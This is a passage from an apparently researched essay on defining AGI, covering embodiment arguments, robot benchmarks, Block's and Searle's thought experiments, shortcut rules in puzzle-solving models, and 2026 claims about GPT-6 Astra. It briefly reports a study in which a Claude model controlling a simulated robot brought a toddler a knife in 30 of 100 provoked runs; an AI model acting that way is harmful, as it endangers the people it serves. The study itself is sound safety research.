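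A woman paralysed from birth is a harder case for the scope claim. She can't make coffee in any kitchen, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A defender could say that an AGI only has to be able to control a suitable body once connected to it. But if doctors restored the woman's movement, she might still fail at first because she has never learned to walk or grip. The most defensible version of the claim is therefore that an AGI must be able to learn to control a body if given one.

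Whether a definition of AGI should require physical ability depends on what the definition is for. Someone planning care home staffing needs to know whether machines can lift and wash people, but someone worried about AI that automates AI research does not.

### What robots could do in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest robot model, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports on a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers, succeeding in 96% of attempts. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

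The result is relevant to the scope claim because it shows a machine doing a physical job in a real factory. However, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind has not published the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. If the 96% is per bracket, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets in a shift would get about 40 wrong. The job also has almost none of the uncertainty of Wozniak's test, because the object and its rough location are known in advance.

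Results on other tasks vary more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples from DeepMind's own tests, where the earlier model often failed completely.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests whether language models not designed to control robots can operate a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, the model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested in ten new scenes in which the room, lighting, layout and task details have changed.

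GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and in 31 of its other 70. Every model tested could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together put only five dishes in the rack. No model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

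One of the ten tasks is the last step of making pour-over coffee. The robot has to pour at least 150 ml of water from a kettle through a dripper and spill no more than 5%. The equipment has already been found and set out, so the task begins roughly where Wozniak's test ends.

Delay is a further problem with real robots. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, points out that language models leave long gaps between commands, partly because the models are slow and partly because of internet delays. Such gaps are acceptable when a robot is moving a chess piece but too long when it has to catch a falling glass.

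But robot control is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks of it. Between August and November 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%, after rising only from 17% to 25% over the previous year. Under the scope claim, the leading systems were therefore not yet AGIs in November 2026, but a definition that puts AGI far off because robots are clumsy might not do so for long.

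### Whether intelligence has to grow out of action

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for the causal claim in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). His argument draws on evolution:

1. Life took more than three billion years to produce animals that sense and move well. Humans appeared in the last few million years, and writing in the last few thousand.
2. The time that evolution needed for an ability is a guide to how hard the ability is.
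3. Sensing and moving are therefore the hard part of intelligence, and reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.
4. AI researchers who start with reasoning have to describe the world to their programs in simplified form, and in doing so they do the hard part themselves.
5. Researchers should therefore build complete creatures that act in the real world, and add higher abilities later.

Brooks's robots followed this plan. Each had several layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and exploring. The robots had no central map and used their sensors to locate walls as needed. One of them, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and took empty drink cans from people's desks.

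The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Acting sensibly requires noticing which facts matter. A program made of explicit facts and rules needs further rules to identify which of them are relevant, and those rules need still more rules, without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because their bodies and needs make some things stand out. A thirsty person sees a glass of water as something to drink, without first considering its weight or price. A computer has no such needs, so it cannot avoid the regress in this way.

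Language models are a problem for both arguments. AI proved difficult mathematical theorems before it could reliably load a dishwasher, which supports Brooks's view that sensing and moving are hard but undermines his view that they have to come first. Dreyfus's regress applies to programs made of explicit rules, but a neural network learns what is relevant from examples. In the 1992 edition, Dreyfus granted that networks might avoid the regress, but he expected them to generalize in ways people would find strange unless the networks had human needs and something like a human body. Some of the odd failures of current models fit that prediction, but their ability to hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject does not.

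Defenders of the causal claim can reply that language models learned from text written by people with bodies. A model that has never held a tap can explain how to replace a tap washer because plumbers and householders who have done the job wrote about it. This is a fair point about where the knowledge came from, but anyone who makes it concedes the main issue, which is whether a system can acquire the results of physical experience by reading, without having the experience itself.

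Cases of severe disability raised the same question long before language models did. In 1950 Turing cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that a machine could learn without legs or eyes if it could communicate with a teacher. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a case closer to that of a language model in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Madeleine, who was sixty, had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She knew books only from listening to other people or recordings, yet Sacks found her exceptionally intelligent and well read.

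Defenders of Cyc, a project to write down common sense as millions of facts for a computer, used Madeleine as a counterexample to Dreyfus. He replied that she still had a body with an inside and an outside, that she felt pain and emotion, and that other people moved her about and talked to her. His reply preserves the causal claim but weakens it a great deal. If feeling and company are enough, people do not need Brooks's years of practice at moving and grasping to develop general intelligence.

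### World models and practice

Current defenders of the causal claim tend to ask for a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and what its own actions would do to them. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argues that AI needs such a grasp of space and physics. LeCun supports the same conclusion with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

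16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, however, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Children blind from birth receive none of it and still grow up with general intelligence.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to guide their movements by sight if they watched without acting. They put kittens in pairs on a small carousel, where one walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to place their paws and avoid a drop normally, but the passengers did not until they had been free to move around for a while. This is good evidence that kittens need action to learn to guide their movements by sight, but the experiment did not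 test whether they need it to reason, as the causal claim requires.

Machines seem to learn a good deal from watching video. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot footage. It could then plan how robot arms should move to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Its developers still needed the robot footage for data about actions.

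A direct test of the causal claim would show whether practice with objects improves reasoning in general. In *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), Jiannan Xiang and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training language models on experience from a simulated home, where an agent did chores and moved objects between rooms. Results improved by an average of 64% on 18 tasks, such as planning a chore or working out where an object had ended up. But many of the tasks closely resembled the training, and the models received all of the experience as text.

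A stronger test would train one copy of a leading model on physical interaction and another on an equal amount of extra text and video, then compare their answers to questions about unfamiliar physical situations. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model of 2026.

The robotics results are indirect evidence against the causal claim. By November, language models held the first two places in Playground's robot index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Brooks had dismissed this possibility, saying in a remark quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* that language was "not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". The models' success may owe more to images and programming than to language, but little of their ability came from moving a body.

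Language models' abilities still fit part of what Brooks said. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four leading language models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a specialized model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Anthropic earlier found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already handle the movement. Evidently, systems can acquire much of the ability to reason about the physical world before they acquire the skill to move in it.

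Touch may be less essential to manual skill than people assume. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges says he expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision, after people had demonstrated such tasks hundreds of times by remote control.

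### Whether words need a body to mean anything

The claim about meaning would still hold even if a disembodied system could answer every question correctly. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the argument in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990) by asking the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

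1. A system that only manipulates symbols can explain a symbol only by means of other symbols.
2. Explanations of that kind never reach the things the symbols stand for.
3. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from an ability to recognize those things.
4. Recognizing things requires senses.
5. The words of a system without senses therefore have meaning for its readers but not for the system.

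Harnad doesn't require a system to have encountered everything it talks about. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognize one. His proposed standard for a machine is the "total Turing test", which requires it to be indistinguishable from a person both in what it writes and in how it interacts with objects and people. His argument is similar to John Searle's Chinese room argument, but Harnad also proposes a solution, which is to connect the symbols to sensors.

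Harnad's second premise is the weakest. Text contains a lot of information about how things are related, and a learner can pick up some of it without seeing the things themselves. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor found that people blind from birth judged the similarity of colours much as sighted people do. They know that orange is closer to red than to blue. Harnad could reply that blind people have many other words grounded in touch and hearing, while a model trained only on text has none. The finding shows that a word can have a useful meaning without direct experience of what it refers to, but not that all of a system's words could.

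The leading models of 2026 handle more than text. Suppose the model that explains how to fix a tap also gets a photograph of the parts and correctly circles the washer. It still can't turn a spanner, so it falls short of the total Turing test and of the scope claim, but it can recognize things, as Harnad's third premise requires. A paralysed woman who can see has the same ability, so the meaning claim does not exclude her either. That claim requires a connection between words and things, and a camera may supply much of that connection without arms or legs.

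A language model that controls a robot connects words to objects more fully. When Artificial Analysis asks Astra to add a number on an abacus, the model has to find the beads, understand what they stand for and move the right ones. Its perfect score is hard to explain if the word "abacus" has no link to the object in front of it. Failing to load the dishwasher isn't evidence against that link, because a system can know what a dish is and still drop it.

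Other failures come closer to what Harnad had in mind. In the contest that 新智元 describes, a model recognized a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. After a hint to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It could evidently find the handles and understand the instruction, but it had not connected what it knew about pots with the one it was holding.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the text version. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood where they were and what was happening, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence about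 ordinary use. But the gap between the two versions shows that a model can use a word correctly in conversation and still fail to apply it to its surroundings, which a text-only test would miss.

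## Should AGI be defined by what a system does or by how it does it?

If a model answers questions about knives sensibly but then brings a knife to a toddler, a capability definition counts only that failure against it. Some critics would also say that the model never understood what a knife is, so even its sensible answers were produced in the wrong way. Under a process definition, that objection could disqualify a system even if it never failed.

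### The case for capability

"Capabilities, not processes" is the first of the principles that Morris and colleagues propose for any definition of AGI. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The effects of an AI system on the world depend on what it can do.
2. Nobody can yet reliably measure the inner processes of large models, whereas people can check whether a contract or a proof is sound.
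3. Different mechanisms can produce the same ability.
4. The way a system works therefore doesn't belong in the definition of AGI.

The first premise is true if "what it can do" covers every situation the system will meet, because two systems that act alike in all of them have the same effects. If they have only passed the same tests, they may still act differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

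The second premise may not stay true. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues accept that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing, may make process measures possible, and that these may matter to future definitions. The premise is also about what can be measured rather than what AGI means. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can't be calculated either, but they reasonably defended it as a definition.

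The third premise is the strongest. Morris and colleagues point out that language models have succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI doesn't require brain-like processes. Burnell and colleagues likewise measure what a system accomplishes, not how, and refer readers to the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A cash register and a shopkeeper with an abacus both add up prices, so they match at the first level but differ at the other two.

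Marr thought that a full explanation needs all three levels, so his scheme doesn't show that a definition should use only the first. The third premise doesn't show this either. It shows that a definition shouldn't require one particular mechanism, but a definition could still exclude some mechanisms, just as a teacher can accept several methods of solving an equation but reject copying from another pupil.

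### Three meanings of "process"

People who argue about process often have different things in mind. A machine that translates Greek shows the difference.

| Meaning | Question about the machine | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Did it need a few books to learn Greek, or millions of translations? | Look at its training data, or see how much text it needs to learn another language |
| Mechanism | Does it work out each sentence from grammar and vocabulary, or retrieve a stored translation? | Study its inner workings, or give it sentences that nobody has written before |
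| Understanding or consciousness | Does the text mean anything to it, and does it have any experiences? | No agreed method |

An objection to requiring consciousness, a human mechanism or the ability to learn in a definition of AGI often doesn't apply to the other two. Morris and colleagues call consciousness impractical as a requirement because scientists don't agree on how to detect it in a machine. That is a good reason to leave consciousness out, but it has no bearing on learning, which ARC-AGI-3 measures by counting actions. Different mechanisms can produce the same ability, which counts against requiring a human mechanism but not against requiring the ability to learn, since many mechanisms can learn. And proof that a translation system only retrieves stored sentences wouldn't settle whether it is conscious, since a tourist reading Greek from a phrase book is conscious without knowing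 the language.

### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives the best-known argument that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He argues against a refined version of the Turing test, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

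People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They might keep that party's personality consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the judge types again, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

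This machine replies sensibly to everything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, using each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but his opponents thought of all the moves.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he doesn't require intelligent systems to work as people do. He describes Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on very different principles from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". Because his view excludes only one kind of mechanism, the third premise in the case for capability doesn't refute it.

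### Could the table exist?

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation has about a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. With the same figures, it would need 10⁷⁵ replies to cover the judge's fifth remark and 10⁹⁰ to cover the sixth, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

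The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, made the point rigorous by calculating how much information space and time can hold and transmit. According to his summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a machine that relied on memorized answers could pass only a Turing test lasting a few seconds.

Block had anticipated the objection. He suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to an 850-word vocabulary or imitating someone who gets bored and rambles, but admitted that these only postpone the explosion. His main reply is that the machine doesn't have to be buildable, only conceivable. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing conceivable could have that capacity without being intelligent.

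That reply succeeds against a theory of what the word "intelligence" means, but it is much weaker against a definition of AGI, which is meant to classify systems that people might build. A definition can still serve that purpose if it misclassifies a machine too large to fit in the universe.

Real memorizing systems hold only part of a table, so a wide enough test exposes them. The program that replays human moves gets a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but it would have nothing to replay in a private one. A single game against one grandmaster would expose Jones. Shieber argues that the Turing test can itself show whether a system meets the extra conditions that critics demand, if they accept very strong evidence instead of logical proof. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further, arguing that even in Block's example, the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its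 inner processing, shows that it is unintelligent.

One could also amend the definition to require sensible replies from a system whose resource needs don't grow exponentially as conversations get longer. Block answers, correctly, that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the inner process. He then proposes another machine, which meets the amended definition by simulating every neuron in your brain and typing whatever you would type. He thinks this machine arguably isn't intelligent either, but that is far less convincing, because no programmer thought of its answers in advance and it could learn a new job as well as you could. A capability definition would count it as an AGI if you would meet the standard yourself, and that seems right.

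### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) raises an objection about understanding against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Searle does not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

His example is a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program can use stored information about restaurants to work out whether he ate the hamburger, even though the story doesn't mention it. Supporters of strong AI said that the program understood the story.

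Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he identifies them all purely by shape. He doesn't know that the texts include a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

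He considers several replies:

- *The systems reply.* Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand.
- *The robot reply.* A program that controlled a robot with cameras and limbs would understand. Searle answers that some of the symbols reaching him could come from a camera, and some that he sends out could move an arm, without his knowing it.
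- *The brain simulator reply.* A program that copied the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand. Searle imagines doing the same with water pipes and valves, and finds no understanding there.
- *The other minds reply.* We know that other people understand only from their behaviour, so we should treat computers in the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it.

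The systems reply is the strongest objection to Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle's answer assumes that nothing in him could understand Chinese unless he did, which the reply's supporters deny. A program that could discuss any story would be far more complicated than the few rules most readers picture, and we may learn little about the whole system from the ignorance of the person carrying out the steps. Searle finds it absurd that the whole system could understand Chinese, but he hasn't disproved it.

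The dispute matters less for a definition of AGI than it seems. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't show that the room lacks an ability or that one mechanism is better than another. He says explicitly that no formal principles would be enough for understanding, whichever ones a machine used to produce its answers. If engineers replaced Block's table with an excellent general method of reasoning, Searle would still deny that the machine understood anything. Block would not, since he expects that a machine with its own powers of learning and problem solving could be intelligent. One can therefore accept Block's argument and reject Searle's.

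If a definition of AGI required understanding in Searle's sense, no test could show that a system met it. Searle concedes that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just as we do, but says we should stop once we learned it was only running a program. Learning this would not change the robot's behaviour or its effect on hospitals or the labour market. Whether a machine has experiences may matter a great deal for how people should treat it, but that is a different question from whether its intelligence is general.

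### Process as evidence

How a system works can still matter even if it isn't part of the definition of AGI. Suppose one program has stored the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and another carries out long multiplication. Both score 100% on a test that stops at 12 × 12, but only the second can work out 13 × 17. This is a difference in what the programs can do, and anyone who knows how they work can predict it without testing them further.

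Engineers treat bridges the same way. They define a safe bridge as one that will carry its load, not as one free of rust. Inspectors look for rust because it helps predict how the bridge will hold up in a future storm.

This view makes sense only if systems sometimes reach right answers by methods that will fail elsewhere. Research on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 suggests that they do. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 simple puzzles, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside". The models had to state the rule as well as give the answer. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the intended idea, used some other pattern that fitted the examples, or was wrong. In the results below, the models received the puzzles as text and could use Python, while the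 human participants saw pictures.

| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This rule gave the right answer only because of the arbitrary numbers used for the colours in the text. A different numbering could have made it fail, and this can't be seen from the score alone.

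The comparison with people has weaknesses. Nobody has checked whether people shown numbers would take similar shortcuts, and about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its answer, although the two agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

Checking the rules a model states can raise an estimate of its ability as well as lower it. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it gave the right answer for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it often found the rule without applying it correctly.

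### Testing a rule in several ways

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without asking a model to explain itself. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in more than one way. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, they asked models to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether new examples follow it
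- make up an example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual format. They passed all five tasks on 21–58% of the puzzles, which was 25–52 percentage points lower, depending on the model. They passed all five tasks on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles.

Part of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings, and people didn't attempt the five tasks, so there is no human score for comparison. It is more telling that models often contradicted a rule they had written correctly as a program, which is hard to explain if a model uses a single understanding of the rule for everything.

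*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual format but gave each puzzle ten test questions. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one question right on 93% of 1,600 new puzzles and all ten right on 23%. If it had either grasped each rule completely or missed it completely, the two figures would be the same. If its successes had been independent, at its overall accuracy of 63%, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of puzzles. The actual result falls between these two cases, which suggests that the model often learned part of a rule, or a rule that worked for only some grids.

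A design that learns partial rules from a few examples may learn fuller ones from more. The same researchers trained a much smaller network, with about 18 million parameters, on three examples of each puzzle, and it answered all ten questions correctly on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it did so on 58%. All the models in the study have openly available weights, and none was among the leading models of 2026. The results show that a model can reach a correct answer using a partial rule, but not how often this happens in the best systems.

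These studies support defining AGI by capability in one respect. Most of the evidence about process came from testing behaviour more widely, and a broad enough capability test would include such checks.

### Looking inside

Interpretability offers more direct evidence. Mondorf and colleagues examined the numbers that Qwen computes internally after reading a puzzle's examples. Puzzles that called for the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar patterns, even when they looked quite different. A randomly chosen puzzle's pattern was more similar to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for visual similarity lowered this only to about 72%.

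The model seems to represent something more abstract than the grid's appearance. But the researchers haven't shown that it uses these patterns to produce its answers, and a model can contain information it never uses.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal mechanisms to predict whether its answers were right. In one task, Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier research had found that such a model checks the price against each limit and then combines the results. To test whether the model was still doing this on a new question, the researchers copied the relevant internal values from that question into the model's processing of other questions it had already answered correctly. If the output changed as the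 mechanism implied, they predicted that the model's answer to the new question was right.

They then altered the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing how the prices were written. A score of 0.5 means a method is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it is perfect. With the altered prices, the new method scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence in its answers scored 0.63 at best. The new method did best on eight of ten such tests.

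This result is the clearest support for treating process as evidence, because knowledge of the mechanism predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But the method had no clear advantage over the model's confidence on exam questions from many subjects, where researchers know little about the mechanism. Most tasks people would want an AGI to do are more like the exam questions than the price task. For now, the second premise in the case for capability holds for most abilities of large models, but no longer for all.

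### Are Chollet's and Wang's definitions about process?

In a podcast interview quoted in Gurevich's *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet calls intelligence a process and skill its output. Gurevich's paper is a dialogue, and his questioner objects that intelligence sounds more like a capacity. The questioner suggests that Chollet may mean that *acquiring* a skill is a process.

Learning takes place over time, but a system either has the ability to learn or lacks it, and an examiner can test that ability from outside by setting an unfamiliar task and counting the system's attempts. Chollet's formula doesn't depend on whether the learner is a neural network, a search program or a person. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the capabilities they require, so they and Chollet disagree less about process than their slogans suggest.

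Chollet's definition depends on more than performance, because it adjusts a system's score for prior knowledge. An observer can't always make that adjustment from behavior alone, as Block's table shows. If the judge taught the table a new word game, it would seem to learn the rules and then play well, because the programmers had already written that conversation. Chollet would give the table almost no credit, but only because he considers where its replies came from.

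This question is about a system's history, not its present workings or consciousness, and it is hard to answer with a number. Gurevich shows that Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty has the same reference machine problem as Legg and Hutter's measure. If a solution takes 100 bits to write and 1 of those bits is new after training, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both figures, the difficulty is almost 1. Evaluators can still ask developers what they trained a system on, but they should not treat the answer as an exact measurement.

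Wang's definition is closer to a true process definition, because under it a fixed procedure isn't intelligent, however well it performs. Block's table would appear to adapt when seen from outside, since its replies depend on everything said so far. Wang would have to know that the table's contents never change in order to exclude it. Even so, he doesn't prescribe hardware or require consciousness, so Searle's argument supports his definition no more than it supports Chollet's.

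### What remains in dispute

Anyone who treats process only as evidence has to accept that Block's machine, if it could exist with a table that covered every task, would be an AGI. Block would say this proves the definition wrong, while a defender of the capability approach would say it shows only that AGI and intelligence are different things. No experiment could settle this disagreement, and it would not change how we classify any machine that engineers could build.

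A more practical disagreement is about how much weight to give evidence about a system's internal workings once it has passed its tests. Interpretability research may suggest that a model with an excellent record relies on a shortcut. Often the best response is to design a test on which the shortcut would fail. If the model passes, the researchers were probably wrong about the shortcut, and if it fails, its record was misleading.

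Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to test in advance. Nobody can test an AI system by putting it in charge of a national power grid during a once-in-a-century storm, and a simulation may leave out whatever would go wrong. In such cases, knowing how the system works may be the best evidence available. People who define AGI by capability can still disagree about whether a system has shown enough of it when nobody knows how it gets its answers.

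## What the definitions say about the AI systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It has since come close to a perfect score in unfamiliar games but failed to meet an employer's standard for office projects, which makes it a good system for comparing the definitions. Outsiders know little about how it works, so they have to judge it mostly by what it has done.

### What Brockman and Huang said

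At a briefing about Astra, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age, he expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

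The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out on 10 September that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he said that Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important. A system that can use any program can attempt most office work, but it may not do it well. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

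### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society compared Astra's record with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The best direct evidence was ARC Prize's evaluation on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had also published its own results, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

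These figures aren't human percentiles, so they don't show directly whether Astra outperforms the median skilled adult. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is probably far higher than any one person would score, because nobody specializes in so many fields. A competent office worker might score higher than 72.6% on the computer tasks.

The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. This seems reasonable for the imitation game, since a new chatbot is unlikely to be worse at conversation than the one it replaces. A system passes the Lovelace test by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. That test makes more sense for hand-written programs. Nobody can trace in detail how a large neural network produces a paragraph, so such a network may pass too easily for the result to mean much.

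Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The results the Society found were in areas that don't require a body, such as software engineering, browsing and science, so they can't show whether Astra would pass the coffee test. Surprisingly, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), even though it defines AGI in economic terms and built GDPval to measure paid work.

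### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they chose ten tasks at three levels of difficulty.

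| Comparable to | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
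| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI systems can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware. Both agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general.

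A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would complete only six of the ten tasks. To reach eight, it would also have to do two of the four that stretch the most proficient people. Hardly anyone alive could do eight, so a system that fails the test might still match people in general intelligence. Forrester, a consultancy, similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This would be a serious fault in a definition, but it matters less in a bet about what would be convincing evidence.

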